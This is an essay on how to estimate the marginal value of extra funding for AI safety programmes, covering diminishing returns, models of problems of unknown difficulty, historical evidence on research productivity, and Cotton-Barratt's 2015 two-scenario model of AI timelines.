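# Estimating the marginal value of extra resources in AI safety under uncertain scenarios and diminishing returns

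## What a marginal comparison of AI safety programmes asks

AI safety is the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm as they grow more capable, with a catastrophe for humanity as the worst case. It has limited money and few researchers, so anyone who supports it has to choose among programmes. A funder with another million dollars, for example, could pay for research on how to keep AI systems under control, courses that train new researchers, or policy work. To do the most good with the money, she needs to know the marginal cost-effectiveness of each option, which is the expected good done by one more unit of resources, given everything that she and others have already committed.

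Each option on her list is a programme, a line of work that a funder can support separately. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on extreme risks from technology, splits the field into technical and strategic work in *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with the Oxford mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. Technical work, such as Dan Weld's research on explainable machine learning, aims to make AI systems more predictable, more transparent and better aligned with human goals. Strategic work is about how society should prepare, and covers arms races, governance and the international politics of AI. Both address the problem directly, while field-building brings in people or money to work on it later, as when the institute supported a summer programme for gifted high-school students in 2015. The sums have since grown, and the British government's AI Security Institute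 has announced 60 grants under a single alignment programme and puts its total support for research on making AI follow human intent at £27 million.

### The average dollar and the next dollar

The invented figures below show how giving the million to the programme with the best record can be a mistake. Each point represents a small, fixed reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe.

| Programme | Spent so far | Benefit so far | Average per $1m | Added by the next $1m |
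|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $10m | 100 points | 10 points | 2 points |
| Policy work | $2m | 12 points | 6 points | 4 points |

Technical research has a much better average than policy, but most of its 100 points came from the early money, which paid for the best projects and people. The next million would go to projects those first grants passed over. The policy programme is small and still has good projects waiting, so the next million would do twice as much there.

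This advantage shrinks as policy work receives more money. Suppose a second million in policy work would add 3 points and a third only 1.5. A funder with three million should then put two into policy and one into technical research, for a total of 9 points, compared with 8.5 if all three went to policy.

The general tool is the returns function, which gives a programme's total benefit at each level of total resources. A programme's average return is its total benefit divided by its total spending. Its marginal return is the slope of the function at its current level of resources, and returns diminish when that slope falls as resources grow. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, says that an extra year of work on a problem tends to achieve less when more work has already been done. He assumes logarithmic returns, under which every doubling of total work adds the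 same benefit.

Nobody can measure points like these directly, and it is even harder to say what one is worth in schools or hospitals. Cotton-Barratt avoided the second difficulty by comparing only different kinds of work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad. The benefits then share a unit, which cancels when he divides one by the other. Such a comparison can rank AI safety programmes against each other, but it can't show whether the field as a whole deserves the money.

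The 4 points in the table are an expected value, which is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Part of the uncertainty is about which scenario will occur. A scenario is a possible future defined by features that change which work is useful, such as when advanced AI arrives. Suppose the million spent on policy would be worth 12 points in a scenario with a probability of 20 per cent and 2 points otherwise. Its expected value is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. Outcomes are also uncertain within each scenario, because projects can fail. The 12 points might themselves be the expected value of a one-in-five chance of 60 points and a four-in-five chance of nothing.

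Finally, the funder should count only her counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with her million and what would have happened without it. If another donor would have paid for the same policy project, her gift frees that donor's money, and her effect is whatever the freed money does elsewhere. Some work would also get done later by somebody else, in which case her gift only makes it happen sooner.

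### The 2015 proposal

In 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between the Centre for Effective Altruism and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed to build a model of this kind for AI safety as a whole. According to the abstract, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the most cost-effective work depends on when human-level AI arrives, which architecture produces it, and whether something better rapidly supersedes the first such system. The abstract favours direct safety work if human-level AI is close, and theoretical work and "capability building" for more distant scenarios. "Capability building" here seems to mean improving the capabilities of the safety field rather than of the machines.

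The same abstract appears almost word for word on a grant page, so the proposal and the grant are one project. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* lists a recommended amount of $119,670 and names Cotton-Barratt, at the Centre for Effective Altruism, as the primary investigator. The award was modest compared with the first-round average of about $176,000 per researcher. That round gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers, according to the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

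That round illustrates the decision the model was meant to help with. The institute promised to rate proposals by expected positive impact per dollar. One criterion was a high product of the likelihood and importance of success, which is effectively an expected value. The institute also considered counterfactual effect, aiming to fund research that would otherwise go undone and to leave to the large public funders what they would support anyway. It had much less to go on when dividing the money between areas. It expected to give roughly 50 per cent to computer science, 20 per cent to policy, 15 per cent to law, ethics and economics, and 15 per cent to education, and said it would adjust these shares to the number and quality of applications. That is a sensible way to run a competition, but it makes the split depend on who applies. A marginal model would instead compare the effect of the last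 dollar in education with that of the last dollar in computer science.

The planned model included uncertainty about which scenario will occur, uncertainty about whether work aimed at a scenario will help, and diminishing marginal returns, all of which affect how the funder should divide her money. If she knew which scenario was coming, she could ignore work aimed at any other. If she assumed that work aimed at a scenario would help once that scenario arrived, she would overrate projects for the distant future, where it is hardest to foresee what will be useful. With constant returns, she would have no reason to spread her money, because the best programme for her first dollar would also be the best for her last.

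The project's lay summary gives reasons for both long-term and near-term work. Its author did not expect superintelligent AI for many years, or on the architectures of 2015, which is a reason to build up the field for the long term. But he also noted that people are better at answering questions that are close at hand, which he called near-sightedness. He added that a larger field may take up the long-term problems later, whereas there will be no second chance to work on the near-term ones. Argument alone cannot settle which reasons prevail, because that depends on their relative sizes. This is presumably why the abstract calls parameter estimation a major part of the project.

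The team planned to use existing probability distributions for the date of human-level AI. Near-sightedness needed new research, which would examine how accurately people had predicted responses to coming challenges in the past. Further estimates would come from expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists for their probabilities. The team then meant to combine everything into a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of features, because the features are probably linked. For example, AI that arrives within ten years is more likely to resemble today's systems than AI that arrives in fifty, so a short timeline also raises the odds that work on today's systems will still be relevant. Finally, the team planned to recommend to the AI safety community and to policymakers how to prioritise between types of work.

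### What the grant produced

No full model of this kind seems to have appeared. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar 2016), a profile from a year into the grant period, lists a talk at a one-day workshop in Oxford that June and three outlines that Cotton-Barratt drafted with Toby Ord and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for the research agenda of a new Strategic AI Research Centre. The institute's page on the 2015 round lists 43 publications by its grantees, none of them his. The list is only a selection, and its entries stop around 2016, so his absence is weak evidence by itself, but no later paper with the promised joint distribution has turned up either. The closest thing in print is *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, which compares work for AI that comes soon with work for AI that comes later. Cotton-Barratt introduced it as a product of the Global Priorities Project, and he does not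 mention the grant in it.

The workshop added to the design. Kumar reports that Cotton-Barratt had developed informal models of the parameters likely to be crucial, and that he now wanted to divide scenarios further into those in which a single actor with AI gains a decisive strategic advantage (roughly, a lead so large that the others cannot resist it) and those in which nobody does. This division would matter to a funder because much depends on how careful one developer is in the first kind of scenario, and on how developers deal with each other in the second.

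In 2017 the grant's title came back as the title of a talk. Cotton-Barratt, in *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, told his audience to expect a "focus on framing, not answers". He listed well over a dozen things that nobody knows about AI, among them how fast progress will be, how many major research groups there will be, how transparent the first very capable systems will be, and how much safety work will get done. Some of these a funder might try to change. Cotton-Barratt gave three tests for a good target:

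- We can significantly affect the variable.
- The variable significantly affects the probability of good outcomes.
- We know which direction is good.

He gave the amount of well-directed safety work as an example of a good target, and timelines (the dates at which AI reaches given capabilities) as an example of a bad one. He did not say in the slides which test timelines fail, but he probably doubted that a small field could move those dates much, or was unsure that moving them would help.

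A variable that fails the tests can still matter a great deal to the decision. Even if nobody can change when advanced AI arrives, the work worth doing is different if it arrives in 5 years than if it arrives in 50. In the slides' formula for such variables, the ratio of the value of two pieces of work equals the odds ratio times the leverage ratio. The odds ratio is the probability of one scenario divided by the probability of the other, and leverage is how much a unit of work changes the outcome if a given scenario occurs. Suppose the 5-year scenario has a probability of 10 per cent and the 50-year scenario 40 per cent, so the odds ratio is 1/4. If a year of work has six times the leverage in the 5-year scenario, the ratio of values is 1/4 × 6 = 1.5, so work on the 5-year scenario is worth more even though that scenario is less likely.

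In *What does (and doesn't) AI mean for effective altruism?*, Cotton-Barratt (2017) described four scenarios for the arrival of transformative AI and the strategy that suits each. If it arrives within 10 years, there is no time for a doctorate, and mainly people who are already well placed can help. If it takes 10 to 25 years, people can build careers, networks and academic fields. If it takes 25 to 60 years, today's leading researchers will be retiring, so solid foundations matter more than speed. Beyond 60 years, he thought prediction was so poor that it was best to build broad institutions and leave the concrete problems to the people who will face them.

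Cotton-Barratt saw some merit in picking the scenario with the highest product of probability and leverage, but warned against applying this rule naively, because leverage changes as people take up the opportunities. In the example above, once enough work has gone into the 5-year scenario to bring its leverage down from six times to less than four times that of the 50-year scenario, the next year of work is better spent on the 50-year scenario. The rule applies to the next unit of work, so a funder has to recompute the product as the totals grow. He therefore argued for a portfolio, and wanted the community to set it by discussing the probability of each scenario, the leverage available in it, and how fast returns to work aimed at it diminish. These are similar to the factors in the 2015 abstract, and the talk gives no numbers for them.

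He concluded from this frame that most projects should have one main scenario in mind, because people who look only for work that is good on every timeline tend to miss the best opportunities. Projects should also check that they do no harm in the other scenarios. For example, telling the world that AI is certainly five years away could conceivably help if that is true. But if AI is really 25 years away, then 15 years after the warning "a lot of people are gonna go, 'We've heard that before'".

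In the interview, the Future of Life Institute describes a second piece of modelling, by Max Dalton, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt's trained in the economics of technological change. Dalton built a mathematical model of how more funding and more people on a safety problem turn into useful progress. It was meant for questions such as how much existential risk falls when money goes into strategy research rather than technical research. Neither the equations nor any results seem to be public. The only finding in the interview is that the model suited technical projects best, because they have clearer feedback loops, while the effect of spending on strategy or ethics was hard to quantify. This is a problem for a model meant to compare technical and strategy research. Seb Farquhar, another colleague, noted at about the same time that strategy, outreach and policy work had not kept up with the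 growth of the field. Other things being equal, diminishing returns would make those neglected areas good candidates for extra funding, but Dalton's model was least able to assess them.

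## How fast returns to research diminish

The faster a growing programme's returns fall, the sooner the next dollar is better spent elsewhere. If each doubling of total funding halves the marginal return, a funder should move on much earlier than if each doubling cuts it by only a quarter. In a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt derived a rate of decline from little more than the assumption that we don't know how hard a problem is.

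### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt starts with a problem that only has to be solved once, such as proving a conjecture or building an economical fusion reactor. He defines its difficulty, D, as the amount of resources needed to solve it. Spending less than D achieves nothing, so the returns function is a single step at D. Nobody knows D in advance, so a funder has to work with a probability distribution for it.

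Cotton-Barratt's posts concern problems whose difficulty people cannot guess even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30 per cent of the probability. Such a distribution is low and smooth on a logarithmic scale, where every factor of ten takes up the same width. His box model replaces it with a flat box that runs from x, the least that could plausibly solve the problem, to y, the most that it could plausibly need.

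The box has a width of ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm, and spending z covers the part between x and z. The chance of success by z is therefore

P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Doubling z adds ln 2 / ln(y/x) from any starting point, so expected returns are logarithmic. The slope, which is the chance that one more unit of resources brings success, is

1 / (z ln(y/x)).

That is the chance as judged at the outset. A funder who has watched the field spend z without success also knows that D is greater than z. She cuts off the part of the box to the left of z and scales up the rest until it sums to one, which puts z in the place of x:

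1 / (z ln(y/z)).

Suppose the box runs from $1 million to $10 billion, so that each factor of ten holds 25 per cent of the probability.

| Spent so far | Chance of success by then | Chance from the next $1m, judged at the outset | Chance from the next $1m, after failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 25% | 1.09% | 1.45% |
| $100m | 50% | 0.109% | 0.217% |
| $1,000m | 75% | 0.0109% | 0.0434% |

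Estimated before any money is spent, the marginal chance of success falls tenfold with each row. If the spending so far has failed, the chance falls by less, because eventual success is still assumed to be certain but must now come within a narrower range of spending. Taken literally, this assumption implies that the chance per dollar would reach its minimum at about $3.7 billion and then rise, since a problem that is certain to be solved by $10 billion must be very close to solved at $9.9 billion.

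That climb is not credible, because it comes from assuming that the problem has a solution within the box. If the funder began with even odds that no amount of money would solve the problem, spending $100 million without success should lower her probability that a solution exists from a half to a third. The chance that the next million solves the problem is then 0.072 per cent instead of 0.217 per cent, and it keeps falling as spending rises to the top of the box.

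For somebody with no idea of x or y, Cotton-Barratt suggests the Pareto distribution, a power law with no natural scale, which he says Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. If the first z units of resources have failed, the chance that one more unit succeeds is α/z, where α sets how quickly the tail thins out. Each further doubling of resources has the same chance of success, however many have failed, and that chance is about 10 per cent if α is 0.15. He suspects that people can guess the width of a box more sensibly than they can guess α. The marginal chance contains the factor 1/z under both the box and the Pareto distribution.

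Using a whole distribution also avoids the common mistake of planning around a single best guess. Suppose a safety problem must be solved by a certain date, the world will have spent $400 million on it by then, and the best guess of its difficulty, D, is $450 million. A funder who relied on that guess would conclude that her extra $100 million will decide whether the problem is solved in time. Under the distribution above, the chance that D lies between $400 million and $500 million is ln(500/400) / ln(10,000), or 2.4 per cent, so the best guess overstates her effect about forty times. If the best guess were $600 million, her money would look useless, but her chance of making the difference would still be 2.4 per cent. That could be an excellent use of $100 million if the problem is important enough.

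### What a dollar of research is worth

To put a value on a chance of success, Cotton-Barratt supposes that a solution provides a benefit B every year, so extra research is useful because it brings the solution forward. He first considers a lone funder who can spend a dollar now or invest it for a year. If total spending so far is z, spending the dollar now has a chance k/z of producing the solution a year sooner, where k is a constant such as the Pareto α, so it yields kB/z on average. Investing it earns interest at rate i. The funder should keep spending until the two returns are equal, at z = kB/i. If i is 3 per cent and k is 1/15 (roughly, even odds of a solution by the time total work reaches a thousand times the work done so far), total spending should reach about twice the annual benefit.

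With other funders in the field, the derivation has three steps.

1. If the solution would have come in a year when the field spends R, an extra dollar today brings it forward by 1/R of a year, which is worth B/R.
2. If spending grows at a steady rate f, the running total z grows at that rate too, and the field crosses the box at an even pace on the logarithmic scale. It reaches y after about ln(y/z)/f years. If the probability of success by then is p, each year has a chance of about pf / ln(y/z).
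3. The gain is smaller if success comes later, because R will have grown. Added up over the years, the gains B/R come to about B/(Rf), with R now standing for today's annual spending. Multiplying by the yearly chance cancels f.

The expected value of an extra dollar is then

pB / (R ln(y/z)).

His example is nuclear fusion. He guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of success by the time spending reaches 100 times the total so far. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the result is 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit per dollar. He takes this as a sign that the world may be underinvesting in fusion and that someone should redo the calculation with better numbers.

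Some inputs matter more than others. If the 50 per cent chance required 1,000 times the resources instead of 100, the estimate would fall only to about $14. If p were 5 per cent, the estimate would fall to $2.20. Cotton-Barratt also counts the money that an earlier solution frees for other uses. In the fusion case, this adds only about nine cents if funding grows at the rate of interest and the freed money does 80 per cent as much good as his own.

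He thought his simplifications would usually make the answer wrong by a factor of two or three at most. One is the assumption that other funders do not react, which matters more when a funder compares several programmes. For AI safety, I expect the treatment of time to matter at least as much. A way of controlling dangerous AI is worth little if it arrives after the catastrophe, whereas a solution to fusion is worth having whenever it comes. With a deadline, the value of extra resources depends on the slope of the success curve at the total the field will have reached by then. The 2015 two-scenario model uses a 1/z rule of this kind.

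The formula also resembles a checklist that GiveWell, which advises on charities, and 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers, have used to compare causes. B is the scale of the problem, 1/R is its neglectedness, and p / ln(y/z) is its tractability. Cotton-Barratt noticed that the logarithm limits how much tractability varies. If the limit y rises from ten times the work done so far to a million times, ln(y/z) grows only sixfold.

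*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 forum post, makes a general argument from a baseline problem that has a 10 per cent chance of being solved with each doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10 per cent chance, and most solvable problems are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rare. Anyone who dismisses a cause 300 times larger because it might be 100 times less tractable is therefore making a very strong claim.

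A commenter asked whether the post's argument assumes its own conclusion. To a large extent it does, because the narrow range follows from assuming logarithmic returns. The post also excludes problems that may have no solution and problems that nobody knows how to attack, and gives teleportation as an example of both. These exclusions leave out much of what safety researchers disagree about. If one person gives a research agenda a 50 per cent chance of ever working and another gives it 1 per cent, their estimates of p differ fiftyfold, and the logarithm does not narrow that gap.

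### Several approaches to one problem

The box model lumps all spending together, but researchers divide theirs among approaches, and when one fails they often can't tell whether it was wrong or whether it was right but the problem was hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models how to search under that ambiguity. The solver can pay a fixed cost at any time to think up a new approach, and each approach has the same chance of being valid. Only effort on a valid approach can bring success, which comes at a random moment, sooner on average if the problem is easy. The difficulty is the same for every approach.

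A solver who knows how hard the problem is should work on one approach up to a fixed amount of effort, then drop it for good and start another, but if she doesn't know, she should return to approaches she has dropped. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75 per cent chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be hard or easy, and success on a valid approach comes twice as fast if the problem is easy. The solver works on her first approach until time 1.06, then works on a second for the same length of time.

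By Wu's formulas, she gives the first approach a 41 per cent chance of being valid when she leaves it, and 43 per cent after the second has failed too. The estimate rises because her probability that the problem is hard has gone up from 60 to 69 per cent, and a hard problem would explain why a valid first approach produced nothing. So she splits her effort between the two until time 2.25, and only then adds a third. The more approaches she has, the more effort she should put into each before adding another.

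Wu also shows when a researcher should stop looking for new approaches. If hard problems can be solved but take longer, she should never stop, even if she would have declined the problem had she known it was hard. After a long run of failure, she comes to believe that all her approaches so far were flawed, and she can't learn how hard a problem is by working on a flawed approach. Her estimate of the difficulty therefore moves back towards her initial estimate, at which she was willing to try. If hard problems are impossible, she should stop after a finite number of approaches.

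Wu's equations have implications for diminishing returns, although he does not set out to measure them. In a version with a continuum of tiny approaches and a known difficulty, the best search has the same chance of success per unit of effort at every stage, so returns do not diminish. This is because Wu assumes an endless supply of equally promising ideas. When the difficulty is unknown, returns diminish only because failure makes the solver more pessimistic, and they level off at the rate for a hard problem, whereas under the 1/z rule they approach zero. The 1/z rule would then underestimate returns on an old problem for which people keep finding new ideas. It also doesn't account for how a field has divided its money, although $100 million spent on one approach leaves more untried than $100 million spent on twenty.

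The paper ends with a model of an investor and an entrepreneur. The entrepreneur bears the burden of thinking up new approaches but gets only a share of the reward, so he stays on each one too long and tries too few. When the difficulty is known, the investor does best to promise a larger share for early success. Learning about difficulty has the opposite effect, because a discouraged entrepreneur needs more inducement to keep exploring. Safety researchers seldom hold equity in their results, so the contract applies only loosely to them. But the underlying problem seems to arise with grants too, and where it does, an extra dollar achieves less than it would under the best search.

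### A field of many problems

A funder usually supports a field with many problems in it. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulty of these problems is spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If people solve the easiest problems first, each order of magnitude of difficulty contains about as many problems as the one below it, so it offers about the same benefit at ten times the cost. Returns are therefore logarithmic, as they were for a single problem, but the curve now describes what the field actually achieves rather than the expected benefit of solving one problem.

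The result depends on the order in which people take up the problems, and Cotton-Barratt compares three rules:

- *Optimal selection* takes them in order of benefit per unit of cost, which requires knowing both.
- *Difficulty-based selection* takes the easiest first.
- *Naive selection* works on all of them in parallel with equal resources, as people might if they knew nothing about them.

Real fields should fall between optimal and naive selection. His example has 100 problems of equal benefit. The easiest has a difficulty of 1, and each of the others is 5 per cent harder than the one before. Because the benefits are equal, optimal selection means taking the easiest problems first. The figures for working in parallel match his, and those for easiest first follow from the same set-up.

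| Resources spent | Easiest first: solved | Easiest first: cost of the next solution | In parallel: solved | In parallel: cost of the next solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 58 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 98 | 81 | 47 |

Under exactly logarithmic returns, the effort needed for the next solution would rise fivefold between the first two rows and double between the last two. The increases are close to these when the easiest problems are solved first. When problems are worked on in parallel, the effort needed rises about fourfold and then by a factor of only 1.4, partly because the remaining effort concentrates on fewer and fewer problems. With 200 problems, 2,000 units no longer come near the end of the list, and the second factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this distortion matters much in practice, since work on a real field tends to turn up new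 questions. That seems right for AI safety, where each new generation of systems brings problems that nobody had listed.

### Returns that fall at other rates

Logarithmic returns are one member of a larger family, which comes from thinking about funding opportunities instead of problems. Suppose the amount of money that a funder could spend at a cost-effectiveness of at least q is A/q^α, where A is a constant. This is a Pareto distribution of opportunities, with a few superb ones and a great many mediocre ones. If funders take the best first and have spent E in total, the best remaining opportunity is the one at which A/q^α = E. Solving for q gives

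q = (E/A)^(−1/α).

The marginal return is thus isoelastic, meaning that it falls as a fixed power of total spending, E^(−η), where η = 1/α. When η = 1, this is the 1/z rule. The field of 100 problems is close to that case because the total cost of all problems up to a given difficulty is roughly proportional to that difficulty.

The size of η makes a large difference. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, set it at 0.375 in 2021 when modelling GiveWell's opportunities, though it has also described logarithmic returns as its default for grantmaking. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, once guessed that ten times the money would accomplish about twice as much, but he offered this only as an intuition about one margin. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017), his guess implies a root function if extended to all scales,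 with an η of about 0.7.

| η | Marginal return after a tenfold rise in total funding | Total benefit after the same rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 42% of its old level | 4.2 times |
| 0.5 (square root) | 32% | 3.2 times |
| 0.7 (Karnofsky's guess) | 20% | 2 times |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 10% | a fixed addition |

Suppose two programmes are equally good at the margin today, and one then grows tenfold. If η = 1, extra resources would now do ten times as much good in the programme that didn't grow, but if η = 0.375, they would do only 2.4 times as much. Doubts about the smaller programme's quality could easily outweigh a factor of 2.4. η could also exceed 1, though one commenter on *Against much financial risk tolerance* was sceptical, on empirical and theoretical grounds, that philanthropic returns fall that steeply.

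Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards the logarithmic form for the difficulty of important breakthroughs, and thought that something like a Pareto distribution might suit opportunities to fund research. He pointed out that there could be any amount of mediocre research to fund, especially once a funder advertises that she will pay for it.

### Where the curves fail

All these curves assume that returns diminish from the first dollar, but for some problems they don't. In a comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, one reader gave the example of a COVID vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease emerged, so under the 1/z rule the first few million dollars would have been extremely valuable. But increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have paid for distribution to billions of people, while increasing it from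 $100 billion to $200 billion could. When solving a problem requires a large, predictable task, the difficulty cannot be less than the cost of that task, and returns are not logarithmic near that cost. Conversely, if people know a slow but certain route that requires 100,000 units, they can be unsure only about whether a shortcut exists, so much of the probability is concentrated at 100,000.

A less extreme version is the S-shaped success curve, on which early work adds little, the middle stretch adds most and late work adds little again. It arises if the difficulty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale instead of a uniform distribution. How much the slow start matters depends on how well people know the difficulty. If the median difficulty is $100 million and the standard deviation is a factor of ten, marginal returns rise only up to about $500,000 and then fall, so the logarithmic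 curve is a fair guide over most of the range. If the standard deviation is a factor of two, they rise until about $62 million. If a funder comes in when $20 million has been spent, each dollar she adds makes the next one more valuable, so she should either help to carry the work well past $62 million or stay out.

New fields can start slowly for practical reasons. Another commenter on the same post had looked into adaptation to extreme heat for a prize competition and found no organisations working on it to fund. The 1/z rule makes a field with almost no spending look almost infinitely attractive, even though spending may be low because nobody there can use a grant yet.

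Organisations also have economies of scale. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* disputes the common claim that a fifth employee must add less than a fourth, since an organisation of a few people often does much better as it grows. This is compatible with diminishing returns across a whole field, but a funder who applies the field's curve to a young group of four will underrate it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* adds that even where returns diminish, a more crowded cause can have the higher marginal return if it started with far better opportunities.

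Donors often use a cruder model, the funding gap. In its strict form, a charity can use money up to some level, and anything beyond that adds no value. The Centre for Effective Altruism doubts that anybody believes this literally and describes two milder forms. A relative gap ends where the next-best charity becomes a better use of money, so it moves whenever the alternatives change. A robust gap ends where returns drop so steeply that comparing the charity with most alternatives would put the end of the gap at the same point.

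The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) argues that expected returns usually fall smoothly. An organisation's opportunities tend to vary gradually in quality. Surplus money can go into hiring or into reserves, which free next year's donors to give elsewhere. Donors also seldom know exactly how much an organisation can use. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $1 million and $3 million, the dollar that brings the total to $2 million has an even chance of being useful. The donor's expected returns therefore decline gradually over that range, even if the real limit is sharp. Funding gaps are still useful for coordination. If donors know that one charity is short of $5 million and another of $2 million, they can split their gifts 5 to 2.

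### What the historical record shows

If returns to research are logarithmic and resources grow exponentially, progress should be steady over time, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises linearly. This prediction can be checked against history. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated at a steady pace while resources rose exponentially, and inferred that returns were logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt found this work only after his own model had led him to look for it, which makes the agreement a little more impressive than if he had built the model to fit.

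He adds the example of new drugs in the United States, where approvals have also been roughly linear in time despite exponentially growing resources. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, the loss of easy discoveries may not be the only cause. Anything else that makes drugs more expensive to develop, such as stricter regulation, would produce the same trend.

A trend like this at least gives the curve a scale. In his illustration, spending on medical research grows by 3 per cent a year and the research adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade. Each 3 per cent rise in total resources then adds 0.6 months, or about 14 months for a doubling. Both figures assume that research caused the whole gain, so any error in that assumption carries over to them.

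The models can also be checked against mathematics. According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a roughly constant percentage of conjectures is proved each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially. If this is a percentage of the conjectures still open, it fits the Pareto version of the single-problem model, in which each doubling of effort has the same chance of solving a problem that is still open. Under the box model, the chance would rise as the effort spent on an old conjecture approached the upper limit.

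Roland Wagner-Döbler's work is the most useful for a young field like AI safety because he separated new fields from old. He found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. A square root corresponds to an η of 0.5, so marginal returns fall more slowly in a new field. Based on his model of a field, Cotton-Barratt also expects early returns to be better than logarithmic. But he was unsure how well a count of notable contributors tracks progress, and I'd put little weight on the exact exponent.

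The best-known figures come from an economics paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which splits growth into the number of researchers and the productivity of each. Across various industries, products and firms, it reports that research effort rose while productivity fell sharply. Its leading example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of chip density, which takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), based on an earlier version of the paper, puts the fall in semiconductor research productivity at about 6.8 per cent a year, a rate that halves it roughly every ten years. Logarithmic returns again predict steady doublings from exponentially growing effort, provided that each doubling counts as one unit of progress.

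Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* disputes this choice of unit, calling it odd to treat exponential growth as the baseline. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. By the article's figures, that doubling takes 25 times as many researchers. A researcher today therefore adds far more transistors to a chip than one in 1970 did, but a much smaller fraction of a doubling. The data cannot settle which unit is right, because that depends on what the progress is for. In AI safety, the relevant unit is risk reduction, and nobody has a historical series for that. Counts of papers or techniques could show rising or falling returns, but they would not measure how much the research reduced risk.

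The wiki entry *Diminishing returns* cites Michael Dickens as arguing in 2016 that work on existential risk and animal advocacy shows no detectable diminishing returns. At the time, AI safety research received less than $10 million a year. His claim is plausible for a field that small, but it is weak evidence against diminishing returns. If a field has spent $20 million so far, another $1 million lowers the marginal return by about 5 per cent even under logarithmic returns, and no grantmaker can measure the value of safety research that finely. The British government's £27 million for alignment research alone exceeds the whole field's annual spending in 2016, and with growth on that scale, the choice of curve affects the estimated marginal return too much for a funder to ignore.

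## The 2015 two-scenario model and the experts' estimates

For AI safety, the total in the 1/z rule depends on how long the field has before it needs a solution. Researchers will have done far less work if human-level AI arrives in ten years than if it arrives in fifty. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt used this to argue that early arrival deserves more attention than its probability alone would justify.

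He divided the future into two scenarios. In AI-soon, people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years of 2015. In AI-later, this happens 20 to 70 years after 2015. He left out later dates because he thought current work would probably matter less for them. He set the cut-off at 20 years based on his impression of where the best strategies diverge, but the formulas also work with a different date.

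As in the grant proposal, AI-soon favours direct work, such as research on how to give a machine the right values. AI-later leaves time to build up the field first, as Toby Ord had recommended. AI-soon may also favour guessing what kind of AI will arrive, so that researchers solve at least some cases in time.

### Direct work

Cotton-Barratt's first model covers work that attacks the problem directly. It gives a unit of work aimed at scenario X an expected value of

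v(X) = p(X) × m(X),

where p(X) is the probability of the scenario and m(X) is the chance that the unit solves the safety problem if the scenario occurs. Under logarithmic returns, m(X) is proportional to n(X)/r(X). Here r(X) is all the relevant work that the field will have done by the time it needs a solution, and n(X) is the relevance factor, the share of a unit of today's work that will still count at that point. Dividing the value for AI-soon (S) by the value for AI-later (L) gives

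v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)].

The odds, p(S)/p(L), favor AI-later, since almost everyone at the time thought it much more likely. Both probabilities are absolute, so p(L) already accounts for the chance that some other catastrophe comes first.

The relevance ratio, n(S)/n(L), accounts for near-sightedness, the risk that current safety research won't apply to the AI that is eventually built. In Kumar's example, researchers make deep neural networks safe, but human-level AI turns out to use a different architecture. This risk is greater the further away human-level AI is, so one would expect the ratio to be above 1.

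The ratio of total work, r(L)/r(S), has the AI-later total in the numerator because each extra unit of work adds less to the chance of success as total work rises. Suppose the field will have done 1,000 researcher-years of relevant work if AI comes soon and 10,000 if it comes later. One more year adds 0.1 per cent to the smaller total and 0.01 per cent to the larger. Under logarithmic returns, equal percentage increases are worth the same, so the extra year raises the chance of success ten times as much in the AI-soon scenario. Cotton-Barratt expected the AI-later total to be much larger because the field would have more time, the world would be richer and AI safety might get more attention.

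His appendix adds a ratio for how widely each problem's difficulty might range. He left it out of the main text because the logarithm keeps it small, as it does with tractability.

### Work that attracts more work

The direct-work model assumes that an extra year of research today leaves everyone else's work unchanged. Cotton-Barratt called this assumption particularly questionable, because work on a problem can draw attention to it and lead to more work. His second model takes the opposite extreme and assumes that past work drives exponential growth in the total work on each problem. Anyone who raises the total by 1 per cent today therefore leaves it 1 per cent higher at every later date.

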